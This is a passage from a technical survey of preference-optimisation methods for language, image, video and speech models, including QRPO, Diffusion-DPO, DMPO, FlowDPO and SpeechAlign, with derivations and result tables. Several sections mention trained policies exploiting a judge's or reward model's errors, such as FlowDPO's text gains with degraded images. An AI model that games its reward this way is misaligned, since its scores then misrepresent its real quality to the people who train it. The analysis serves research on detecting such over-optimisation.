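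Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's answers, so in principle one could estimate it by sampling. However, a few extremely high scores dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples if scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. KTO, covered earlier, avoids this problem by dropping Z and using good-or-bad labels.

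Direct reward optimisation (DRO) trains a value function V(x) to supply the missing term:

(r(x, y) − V(x) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))²

In the example, V must learn to output 0.55. But if each prompt has only one scored answer, V could copy that answer's score, and the loss would fall to zero with the policy unchanged. DRO therefore relies on V learning patterns shared across prompts. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their experiments because it is less simple than DPO and had no open implementation.

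Noise-contrastive alignment needs several scored answers to each prompt. It uses one softmax to turn the scores into target shares and another to turn the policy's implicit rewards into current shares, then trains the policy to bring the current shares closer to the targets. For answers scored 9, 8.9 and 2, the targets are 52.5%, 47.5% and 0.05%. The current shares all start at one third, so the first update favours both good answers over the poor one. Z(x) cancels because it shifts all three implicit rewards equally. A variant called NCA, which Gorbatovski and colleagues included in their comparison of losses, also sets the level of each implicit reward separately.

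### Replacing the score with a rank

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) avoids estimating Z(x) by changing the reward. Before training, the reference model writes some answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The new reward q is the share of these answers that score no higher than the training answer. With enough samples and few tied scores, the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on this scale, whatever the original scores looked like. Z is then the same for every prompt:

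Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/β) dq = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

The optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by e^(q/β) / Z. At β = 0.5, Z is 0.5 × (7.39 − 1) = 3.19, so a top-ranked answer (q = 1) becomes 7.39 / 3.19 = 2.3 times as likely. The loss is the squared difference between the target q − β · log Z and the answer's implicit reward.

| Rank q | Change in probability, β = 0.5 | Change in probability, β = 0.1 |
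|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | × 2.3 | × 10 |
| 0.75 | × 1.4 | × 0.82 |
| 0.50 | × 0.85 | × 0.07 |
| 0 | × 0.31 | × 0.0005 |

An answer should become more likely if it ranks above 0.58 at β = 0.5, or above 0.77 at β = 0.1. Below those targets, a fall in a top-ranked answer's probability always raises its own loss, whereas DPO can lower its loss while both answers in a pair become less likely. The optimal policy resembles choosing the best of 1/β + 1 samples from the reference model, which is 3 samples at β = 0.5 and 11 at β = 0.1. (The published code simplifies log Z in a way that is accurate for β of 0.1 or less. At β = 0.5 it would give 2.0 instead of 2.3.)

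Converting scores to ranks also discards the size of the gap between scores. Two answers that score 8.9 and 9 get the same rank if no reference answer scores between them, but their ranks differ by 0.5 if half the reference answers do. QRPO therefore measures the difference in quality between two answers by the share of the reference model's answers that score between them.

### Binary labels, score gaps and ranks compared

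Matrenok and colleagues compared four methods using the same reward model, ArmoRM. DPO and SimPO used only which answer scored higher, REBEL used the gap between the scores, and QRPO used the rank. Each method had the same tuning budget, with 225 trained models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model and prompts | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
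| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

The comparison of DPO with REBEL is the closest test of whether score gaps add anything to binary labels, and REBEL never beat DPO by more than 0.1 points. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score was the share of tests passed, DPO reached an average pass rate of 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. QRPO reached 32.7%, starting from 20.9%.

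QRPO's lead probably comes from giving each answer its own target rather than from fine distinctions between scores. On Magpie-Air it used one reference answer per prompt, so q could only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the training answer beat that single sample from the reference model. On UltraFeedback it used three, which allow four ranks. Extra reference answers helped when the reference model had written the training answers, but made little difference when a stronger model had.

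Training on scores may preserve a reward model's correction for length bias, which binary labels lose. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to counteract the bias towards long answers. Among the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the implicit rewards of DPO and SimPO rose with answer length, even though SimPO's answers were shorter on average than DPO's. The implicit rewards of QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting the scores to binary labels brought the bias back.

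### Ordered categories

People often find it easier to say "slightly better" or "significantly better" than to give a number. Afsharrad and colleagues treat such labels as regions on a line. Let s be the difference between two answers' rewards. Learned thresholds ζ divide the line into regions, and a label falls in the region between ζ_a and ζ_b with probability

σ(ζ_b − s) − σ(ζ_a − s)

Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and s = 2. The model then predicts "significantly better" with probability 0.27, "better" with 0.35, "slightly better" with 0.20, "about equal" with 0.11 and one of the three "worse" labels with 0.08. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together, so nobody has to decide in advance how much stronger "significantly better" is than "better".

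The experiments trained reward models, not DPO policies, on two datasets with seven-level human labels. The baselines set the strengths by hand, as fixed offsets, weights on the loss or soft labels. The next table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over three base models and both datasets.

| How the method uses the label | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 75.4% | 62.8% |
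| Weight on the loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned thresholds came first in seven of the 12 individual comparisons. Their lead over the best baseline is small, and all runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with other seeds.

The comparison with binary labels is more favourable. Trained on the same dataset, a Llama reward model made 433 ranking errors on RewardBench with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and 282 with learned thresholds. The average size of an error also fell by 87%, but that figure is less informative because rewards have no fixed scale and the method penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep rewards small.

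Replacing s with DPO's margin would turn this into a policy loss. Afsharrad and colleagues derive that version but have not tested it.

### Pairs that end in a tie

Dataset builders usually discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues keep them by replacing Bradley-Terry with models that give a tie its own probability. One of the two models that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use dates from 1967 and is due to Rao and Kupper:

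P(win) = σ(margin − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(margin − α) · σ(−margin − α)

With e^α set to 3, equally good answers tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the preferred answer wins with probability 0.71, ties with probability 0.25 and loses with probability 0.04. For a pair labelled as a win, the loss is the same as ODPO's with a fixed offset. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss pulls the margin towards zero.

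To test this on translation, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as preferred, made the results worse, but adding them with the new losses did not. The best scores with the new losses were about the same as those of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the policies stayed closer to the reference model. Results on Reddit summaries were similar.

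In the same experiment, the policy trained with DPO only on clear pairs usually predicted a preference close to 0% or 100% on new pairs of near-equal translations. At β = 0.1, its margins on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the policy trained with the Rao-Kupper loss.

### Continuous-Utility DPO

Mathematical solutions can be partly right, and a correct-or-incorrect label ignores that. Continuous-Utility DPO (CU-DPO), which Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced in February 2026, scores each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model acts as the judge. The method proceeds in four steps:

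1. A model solves 450 problems with eight prompted strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step.
2. DPO trains it to prefer the highest-scoring strategy for each problem to the other seven, using 3,150 pairs.
3. The base model revises solutions that scored below 0.4, and the program keeps revisions that improve the score.
4. DPO trains on 2,680 more pairs, each comparing two solutions that use the same strategy.

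Despite the name, the loss is ordinary DPO. The scores determine which solutions are paired and which one in each pair is preferred, but the size of the gap between them does not enter the loss.

Mohsin and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the difference between two solutions' implicit rewards equals the difference between their scores. This result requires the higher-scoring solution to win with probability σ(score gap), which can't exceed 73% because the scores lie between 0 and 1. In the actual dataset, the higher-scoring solution always wins, so the loss has no finite optimum. The researchers also find that implicit rewards rise almost linearly with the scores, but that can happen without the differences being equal.

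According to a second theorem, ranking K solutions to each of N problems takes about NK scores or about NK² log K binary comparisons. Scores should therefore be more efficient by a factor of about K log K, which Mohsin and colleagues put at 24 for eight solutions. However, the comparisons in their model contain no errors, and eight solutions form only 28 distinct pairs. A sorting algorithm could rank them with at most 16 comparisons, compared with eight scores. The large advantage therefore depends on drawing pairs at random, with repeats.

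| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, 8B | DeepMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO, correct-or-incorrect labels | 65.3% | 43.2% |
| CU-DPO | 69.8% | 48.7% |

CU-DPO clearly did better, but it also taught the model to choose a strategy and used revised solutions, so the scores may not account for the whole gain. A narrower comparison varied the amount of data in the second training phase. With a quarter of the data, binary DPO won 46.8% of held-out comparisons and CU-DPO won 45.6%. CU-DPO led 52.6% to 50.7% with half the data, and 58.9% to 56.4% with all of it. Results for two other models showed the same pattern. Mohsin and colleagues explain that binary labels give a stronger signal when there is too little data to calibrate the scores. The second theorem might suggest the opposite, since it predicts that scores help most when data are scarce.

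### Noisy scores and exploitable judges

Scores are less consistent than comparisons, as OpenAI found with its early labellers. How much this matters depends on the kind of inconsistency. If one rater scores every answer a point higher than another does, the gap between two answers scored by the same rater stays the same. If a rater spreads scores more widely, the gaps change but the ranks don't. Using gaps therefore corrects for the first difference and using ranks corrects for the second, but neither works when different raters score the answers to the same prompt.

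Learned thresholds can also compensate for some systematic labelling errors. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little harm, but heavier random noise was harmful.

Random noise is in some ways a bigger problem for binary labels than for regression. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and nothing else is known about the answers, a pair scored 9 and 8.9 has a 44% chance of being in the wrong order. DPO treats that order as certain, while regression aims for a margin of only 0.1. Large mistakes affect regression more. If a judge wrongly gives the better answer a 2 and the other a 9, regression starts with a push of 14 in the wrong direction, whereas DPO's push starts at 0.5 and never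 exceeds 1. Soft labels have the same upper limit as DPO, so they are a safer way to use scores from an unreliable judge.

A model that supplies scores can also be exploited like any other reward model. Training on a fixed dataset reduces this risk because the policy cannot search for new answers that the judge overrates, but repeated rounds bring the risk back. A finite target does not remove it, since a policy that matches a wrong score exactly has still learned the mistake. Binary labels carry the same risk if the same model produced them. Measured results, such as test pass rates or the protein properties covered in a later section, depend less on a model's scoring, though a policy can still exploit gaps in the tests. When a model supplies the scores, a different judge should check the trained policy for over-optimisation, ideally with some human comparisons.

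## Image and video models

DPO needs the probability of a finished output. A language model can compute it easily by adding up one log-probability per token. Calculating it for the diffusion and flow models that generate images and video takes too much computation to do during training. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the probability with a measure of how well the model removes noise from an image.

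### Generating an image by removing noise

A diffusion model learns from images mixed with random noise. For a clean image x₀ and noise ε, the training program computes

x_t = α_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε

where t runs from 0 (clean) to T (almost pure noise). The network receives x_t, the step t and the prompt c, and learns to predict ε. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise is −0.5, α_t is 0.8 and σ_t is 0.6, so that the noisy pixel is 0.34. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, its squared error is 0.01 and the implied clean value is 0.725. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step. Many samplers also add a smaller random amount back each time. A flow model instead learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which each noisy image should move towards a clean one, and usually follows it without further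 randomness.

A diffusion model can reach the same image through many sequences of noisy images, and the image's probability is the sum over all of them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the deterministic version avoids this sum but requires solving a differential equation for every image, which also takes a lot of computation. Differentiating through all the steps can make the gradients vanish or explode.

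### Moving the reward to the denoising path

The probability of one complete path is much simpler, because it is a product of steps:

π(x₀, …, x_T | c) = p(x_T) · π(x_(T−1) | x_T, c) · … · π(x₀ | x₁, c)

Diffusion-DPO therefore assigns the reward to the path and penalises the KL divergence between the policy's paths and the reference model's. This divergence is never smaller than the one between finished images, so the penalty is at least as strict. The original derivation then carries over with paths in place of answers, and the normalising sum again cancels between two paths for the same prompt. Both models start from the same noise, so p(x_T) cancels too. If k_t is the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of step t, the margin is

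β · Σ_t (k_t on the preferred path − k_t on the rejected path)

The dataset contains finished images but not the paths that led to them, and computing every step of a path would take hundreds of network evaluations. Jensen's inequality makes it unnecessary to compute every step. Because −log σ is convex, the loss at an average margin is at most the average of the losses at each margin. For example, margins of 2 and −2 average to zero, where the loss is 0.693, while the two losses average 1.127. The program can therefore choose one step at random, multiply its contribution by T and minimise the resulting loss, whose average is an upper bound on the original loss.

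To obtain the noisy images for that step, the program adds noise to the two finished images. This stands in for the paths the model itself would have taken. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution, whose log-probability is a constant minus a multiple of a squared distance, so the log-ratio becomes a difference of squared errors. The loss is

−log σ(−B · (Δ_w − Δ_l)), where Δ = ‖ε_θ − ε‖² − ‖ε_ref − ε‖²

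Here ε_θ and ε_ref are the noise predictions of the policy and the reference model. Δ is negative when the policy denoises an image better than the reference model does. B combines β, T and a weight for the noise level. (Lai and colleagues end with a simplified formula that omits −log σ. Without it, training would keep pushing up the error on rejected images at full strength, so the version above is the one to implement.)

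Each update needs four predictions, just as language-model DPO needs four log-probabilities. But the method follows less exactly from RLHF than language-model DPO does, because its derivation applies the penalty to denoising paths instead of final images, minimises an upper bound on the loss, and replaces the model's own paths with ones made by adding noise to images.

### Results on Pick-a-Pic

The usual training set is Pick-a-Pic V2, in which people chose between two images generated from the same prompt. After removing ties, which made up about 12% of the data, it has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*). Wallace and colleagues used this dataset to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open image model, and reported that people preferred the result to the original.

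Li and colleagues propose another loss for the same data, DMPO. With u for the Diffusion-DPO margin, it is

σ(u) · log(σ(u) / (1 − α)) + σ(−u) · log(σ(−u) / α)

This loss is the KL divergence from the policy's predicted preference to a target of 1 − α for the preferred image. At α = 0.01 the minimum is at u = 4.6. Conservative DPO has the same minimum but measures the divergence in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues argue that their direction makes the model concentrate on the most preferred kind of image rather than spread over all acceptable kinds.

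With only two outcomes per pair, DMPO and DPO differ in practice only in how they weight pairs. At u = 0, DMPO weights a pair by 1.15 and DPO by 0.5. At u = −4, the weights are 0.15 and 0.98, so pairs that the policy gets badly wrong have little effect on training under DMPO, much as under KTO.

PickScore and ImageReward are models trained to predict which images people prefer. The table gives their average scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts. SD means Stable Diffusion.

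| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward | SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.2066 | −0.15 | 0.2203 | 0.51 | 0.2223 | 0.98 |
| SFT | 0.2124 | 0.50 | 0.2224 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2106 | 0.08 | 0.2256 | 0.76 | 0.2281 | 1.22 |
| DMPO | 0.2165 | 0.54 | 0.2264 | 0.86 | 0.2294 | 1.25 |

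Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beats Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5, probably because Pick-a-Pic's images came from an early SDXL and a fine-tuned version of SD 1.5, so the weaker model improves just by imitating them. SDXL has less to gain from imitation, so the preference comparisons help it more. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO, which uses likes and dislikes on single images. Diffusion-KTO also did much better than Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5, with an ImageReward of 0.53.

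DMPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward shrinks from 0.47 on SD 1.5 to 0.02 on SD 3.5 Medium. The lead may also depend on the implementation. On another set of prompts, HPS V2, Li and colleagues report PickScores on SD 1.5 of 0.2195 for DMPO and 0.2133 for Diffusion-DPO. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reimplemented DMPO in *Diffusion-SDPO*, and on those prompts their version and Diffusion-DPO both scored 0.2131.

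### Labels for individual steps

Diffusion-DPO applies one preference label to every denoising step and every part of the image, though the label may not fit all of them. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) found that the better of two finished images does not always score higher at the intermediate, noisy steps.

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces D3PO, which treats each of the model's actual denoising steps as an action in reinforcement learning. The model generates two images, a person picks one, and DPO compares the probabilities of individual steps from the two paths. Working one step at a time saves memory. Yang, Tao and colleagues estimate that each step needs about 6 GB even when only add-on layers are trained, so a path of 20 to 50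 steps would need more than 100 GB.

D3PO's derivation leaves out a normalising term that depends on the current noisy image, similar to V* in the token-level account of DPO. That term cancels only if both steps start from the same noisy image, but two separate denoising paths pass through different noisy images. In tests that used known scores in place of human choices, D3PO did about as well as methods that trained on the scores directly. With human feedback, it produced fewer distorted hands and bodies.

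Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) does start both steps from the same image. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, describe the procedure:

1. From one noisy image, sample several possible next steps.
2. Score them with a preference model that can judge noisy images.
3. Run DPO on the best and the worst.
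4. Continue from one of the candidates, chosen at random.

The two images in such a pair have nearly the same layout, so the comparison depends on fine detail. On SDXL, SPO raised an aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36, while Diffusion-DPO reached 6.02. ImageReward rose from 0.54 to 1.08 with SPO and to 0.94 with Diffusion-DPO. But Liang and colleagues report that SPO barely improves how well images match their prompts, and it needs random denoising steps, which standard flow models lack. It also brings back a separate preference model, which they trained by adding equal noise to both images in a pair. This assumes that the noise preserves the images' preference order, which the finding about intermediate images calls into question. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the diffusion model itself as the preference model, since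 it can already interpret noisy images.

*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) keeps Diffusion-DPO's fixed pairs and needs no preference model. It gives the example of a robot that should have the number 42 on its chest. One image may win only because its number is legible, yet Diffusion-DPO also trains on differences in background and lighting. ToPO adds the same noise to both images and measures where, and at which noise levels, the frozen reference model's errors differ. It gives those places and levels more weight, especially regions that the model's attention links to words in the prompt. In a blind study with SDXL, people preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons.

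### When both images get worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the difference between Δ_w and Δ_l, so it can fall even when the policy gets worse at denoising both images. Suppose B is 2,000. Values of this size are typical because the errors change so little. If training raises the preferred image's error by 0.001 and the rejected image's by 0.003, the margin is 2,000 × 0.002 = 4, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.018. Lowering the errors by 0.003 and 0.001 respectively would have given the same loss. The case where both errors rise is the image version of likelihood displacement in language models.

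Fu and colleagues found this happening when they trained SD 1.5. Both errors rose while the margin widened, and long runs produced oversaturated colours and damaged textures. Their remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, appeared in November 2025. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the preferred and rejected images' errors with respect to the network's output. The method multiplies the rejected image's gradient by

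λ = (1 − μ) · ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

and limits λ to the range from 0 to 1. If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, lowering the preferred image's error does not conflict with raising the rejected one's, and λ is 1. For example, if g_w = (3, 1) and g_l = (4, 2), then ‖g_w‖² is 10 and the inner product is 14. An ordinary update changes the preferred image's error in proportion to −(10 − 14) = 4, an increase. Multiplying the rejected gradient by 10/14, or 0.71, reduces the change to zero, and any smaller multiple makes the error fall.

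The guarantee holds only for small steps and strictly requires gradients with respect to the model's parameters. Computing those raised the time per training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Using gradients with respect to the model's outputs instead adds about one second, and the constant μ provides a safety margin for this approximation.

The next table gives scores on the HPS V2 prompts.

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
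|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| SFT | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |

Diffusion-SDPO shows a large improvement on SD 1.5, but SFT does about as well. Fu and colleagues set μ to 0.9 for this model, which cuts the rejected image's gradient to at most a tenth of the limit whenever the two gradients conflict, so training comes close to imitating the preferred images. Holding λ constant achieved about two thirds of the PickScore gain. SDXL is a better test because SFT made that model worse. On SDXL, Diffusion-SDPO improved only slightly on Diffusion-DPO.

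Ordinary DPO had almost no effect on Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. DPO with the rescaled gradient raised the model's score on an editing benchmark from 4.00 to 4.11.

### Flow models and drift

For flow models, the loss has the same form but uses errors in predicted velocity instead of predicted noise. With t running from 0 at the image to 1 at the noise, the noisy image is (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε and the velocity the model should predict is ε − x₀. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, call this version FlowDPO and argue that it can push a model away from realistic images.

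Han and colleagues assume that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. The optimal policy in DPO's derivation multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it can't produce anything the reference model never would. The loss used in practice doesn't impose this limit. It also rewards larger errors on the rejected image, and moving off the surface is one way to increase them. Han and colleagues prove that a small update takes an output off the surface if any part of the resulting movement is perpendicular to the surface, but they don't prove that every FlowDPO update does this. A smooth flow that starts from normally distributed noise gives every image some probability, so "off the manifold" has to mean extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

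A toy experiment shows the effect on data from a curved surface in three dimensions, with two preferred bumps and a dispreferred dip between them. Starting from a model trained on the whole surface, FlowDPO at β = 1 put 92% of its samples in the preferred regions, but none of them were on the surface. At β = 100, 88% were on the surface, but only 43% were in the preferred regions. Fine-tuning on preferred samples alone put 94% in the preferred regions and 88% on the surface.

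Han and colleagues' alternative, ThermoDPO, adds the preferred sample's own error to the loss. Leaving out a weight that depends on t, the loss is

τ · log(1 + e^((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + e^(E_w/τ))

where E_w is the policy's squared error on the preferred sample and τ is a temperature. Without the last term, this is the FlowDPO loss with β = 1/τ, multiplied by τ. With it, a larger error on the preferred sample costs something even when the rejected one gets worse faster. In the toy experiment, 93% of samples were preferred and 92% were on the surface.

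They also trained SD 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for correctly written text. The table shows text accuracy and three measures not used in training: GenEval, which checks objects and their attributes, and two learned scores of image quality and preference.

| Method | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
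| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO improved the text but made everything else worse, which Han and colleagues interpret as reward exploitation caused by drift. ThermoDPO had the best average gain across the four measures, but fine-tuning on the preferred images did best on each of the three non-target measures.

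The damage also depends on the guidance scale used in sampling, which sets how strongly the prompt steers generation. The table uses a scale of 4.5. At a scale of 2.0, FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93 and improved both learned scores compared with the untrained model at the same scale. Only GenEval fell, from 0.53 to 0.49.

The type of preference probably matters as well. Li and colleagues trained the same base model with DPO on general human preferences, and nearly all their measures rose. People mark down ugly images, whereas text-recognition software checks only the letters.

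### Generators that need only a few steps

Some newer models, such as SDXL-Turbo, generate an image in one or a few steps. The Diffusion-DPO derivation does not apply to them because it relies on a long chain of small denoising steps. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, September 2026) instead estimates probabilities from samples. The policy and the reference model each generate 12 images for a prompt from the same random noise, and a separate network converts every image into a list of features. Each model's estimated probability for an image in the dataset is the image's average similarity to that model's 12 samples, measured with a bell-shaped function of the distance between their features.

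If the preferred image has an average similarity of 0.30 to the policy's samples and 0.20 to the reference model's, its log-ratio is log 1.5 = 0.41. If the corresponding similarities for the rejected image are 0.10 and 0.20, its log-ratio is −0.69, so the margin is 1.10β. The ordinary DPO loss then moves the policy's samples towards the preferred image and away from the rejected one. Generating images during training would be slow for an ordinary diffusion model but is practical here.

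Lee and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true DPO loss as the number of samples grows. But an accurate density estimate over thousands of features would need far more than 12 samples, so the proof explains little about why the method works in practice. Using 8 or 24 samples gave almost the same PickScore. In a human study with 80 prompts, the method raised SDXL-Turbo's average rating for matching the prompt from 3.68 to 4.20, and for appearance from 3.15 to 3.86. The better of two rival methods reached 3.77 and 3.29.

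### Video and online reinforcement learning

The same losses work for video, with x₀ standing for a whole clip, and FlowDPO came from research on video generation. One label then covers many frames as well as every region and noise level. A clip may lose because of a flicker lasting a fraction of a second, but the label doesn't show when the flicker happened.

Reinforcement learning scores new images or clips from the current model instead of using fixed pairs. It has a similar problem assigning credit, because the reward arrives only after the last step, as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains. But it doesn't need the probability of the finished output. *VGGRPO* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to make generated video geometrically consistent, uses the exact log-probability of each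 random denoising step. Training can therefore make every step leading to a high-scoring result more likely, and the scoring program doesn't have to be differentiable.

A standard flow model has no random sampling steps, so GRPO can't be applied to it directly. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, adds noise during sampling so that each step has a probability, then applies GRPO. Every step in generating an image is assigned that image's advantage.

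Reinforcement learning needs complete new images for each update, and each image takes many denoising steps, while Diffusion-DPO trains on a single random step of existing images. But reinforcement learning can correct the model's current mistakes, and a program can often check the result, for instance by reading the text in an image or counting its objects. In such cases, image generation resembles the programming tasks on which reinforcement learning clearly beat DPO for language models.

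For images the evidence is less direct. DMPO, Diffusion-SDPO, ThermoDPO and FestDPO improved on earlier versions of DPO, but their experiments did not include Flow-GRPO, so they don't show how these methods compare with it. SPO, which Liang and colleagues classify as online reinforcement learning although it uses a DPO loss, beat Diffusion-DPO on all four of their measures. But SPO also changed the labels and added a preference model, so its advantage may not come only from using fresh samples.

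*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists Stable Diffusion 3 as a released model trained with DPO. Versions of SD 1.5 and SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO are also publicly available, and many of the comparisons above use them as baselines.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Most of these results are scores from models that predict human preferences, and the scores are not independent of the training. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the same dataset of human choices that most of the methods learn from, and SPO's preference model started as a copy of PickScore. A higher PickScore can therefore mean that a method has learned the preferences and errors in one dataset. Image models can exploit such errors, just as language models exploit a judge's preference for long answers.

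The scores also depend on details of the test. Li and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both compared the original SDXL with the Diffusion-DPO version on the HPS V2 prompts, using the same guidance scale and 50 denoising steps. Li and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore from 0.2271 to 0.2314, while Fu and colleagues found that it lowered PickScore from 0.2290 to 0.2288. Many of the claimed improvements are smaller than the difference between these two results.

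Human studies have been small. Li and colleagues used 100 prompts and found that people preferred DMPO's images to those of every method it was compared with on SD 1.5. Han and colleagues used 30 prompts, so if each prompt counts as one vote, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

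## Audio, proteins, robots and diffusion language models

Unlike image models, many speech and protein models generate their output one token at a time, so the DPO loss applies to them unchanged. Robot policies also choose one action at a time, but people often compare fragments of behaviour that end in different situations. Diffusion language models produce ordinary text, but a program can only estimate its probability.

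| Output | Stand-in for the answer's log-probability | Source of preferences | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech tokens | None needed: exact sum over tokens | Real recordings, or automatic scores of the model's own speech | Transcription errors, voice similarity, listeners' ratings |
| Audio from a flow model | Error in predicted velocity, with the sign reversed | Automatic match between sound and description | Automatic scores, listeners' rankings |
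| Protein sequences | None needed if the model writes in order | Laboratory measurements or a structure predictor | Stability prediction, laboratory tests |
| Robot behaviour | Sum of the log-probabilities of a segment's actions | Comparisons of segments | Success in simulated tasks |
| Text from a diffusion model | Random estimate of a lower bound | Mostly reward-model rankings | Benchmarks |

### Speech written as tokens

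An audio codec converts sound into tokens and back. In *SpeechAlign*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a two-stage model. The first stage generates the coarsest layer of speech tokens from text, in order, and the second adds seven layers of detail. DPO changes only the first stage, so the log-probabilities cover the coarse tokens and not the finished sound.

For each of 50,000 sentences, the preferred answer was the tokens of a real recording and the rejected answer was the model's own tokens, so building the pairs required no human raters. As a check, listeners compared 100 pairs converted back to sound. They preferred the real tokens in 71% of pairs and the model's in 8%, and called the rest ties. After each round of DPO, the updated model generated new rejected answers.

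The table gives results on held-out text. The word error rate measures the mistakes in a speech recogniser's transcript, and listeners rated the other two qualities from 1 to 5.

| Training | Word error rate | Sound quality | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.2% | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| More SFT on real recordings | 8.0% | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| PPO | 7.1% | 3.60 | 3.87 |
| DPO, one round | 6.7% | 3.20 | 3.33 |
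| DPO, three rounds | 6.0% | 3.73 | 3.93 |

With speakers from another dataset, DPO still made fewer errors than PPO (7.9% against 8.5%), but listeners rated PPO slightly higher. A fourth round of DPO made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's answers had become too similar to the real ones to provide a contrast. The second stage may also have left little room for improvement in the first, since in a separate test it had a 5.9% error rate even with the tokens of real recordings.

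Using real recordings as preferred answers can also make a model worse. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used them to train CosyVoice, a stronger model with an initial error rate of 3.9%. DPO raised the error rate to 4.6% at β = 0.1 and to 29.8% at β = 0.01. Converting the recordings into CosyVoice's tokens had removed most of their advantage in intelligibility, so the pairs may have taught the model little about clear speech.

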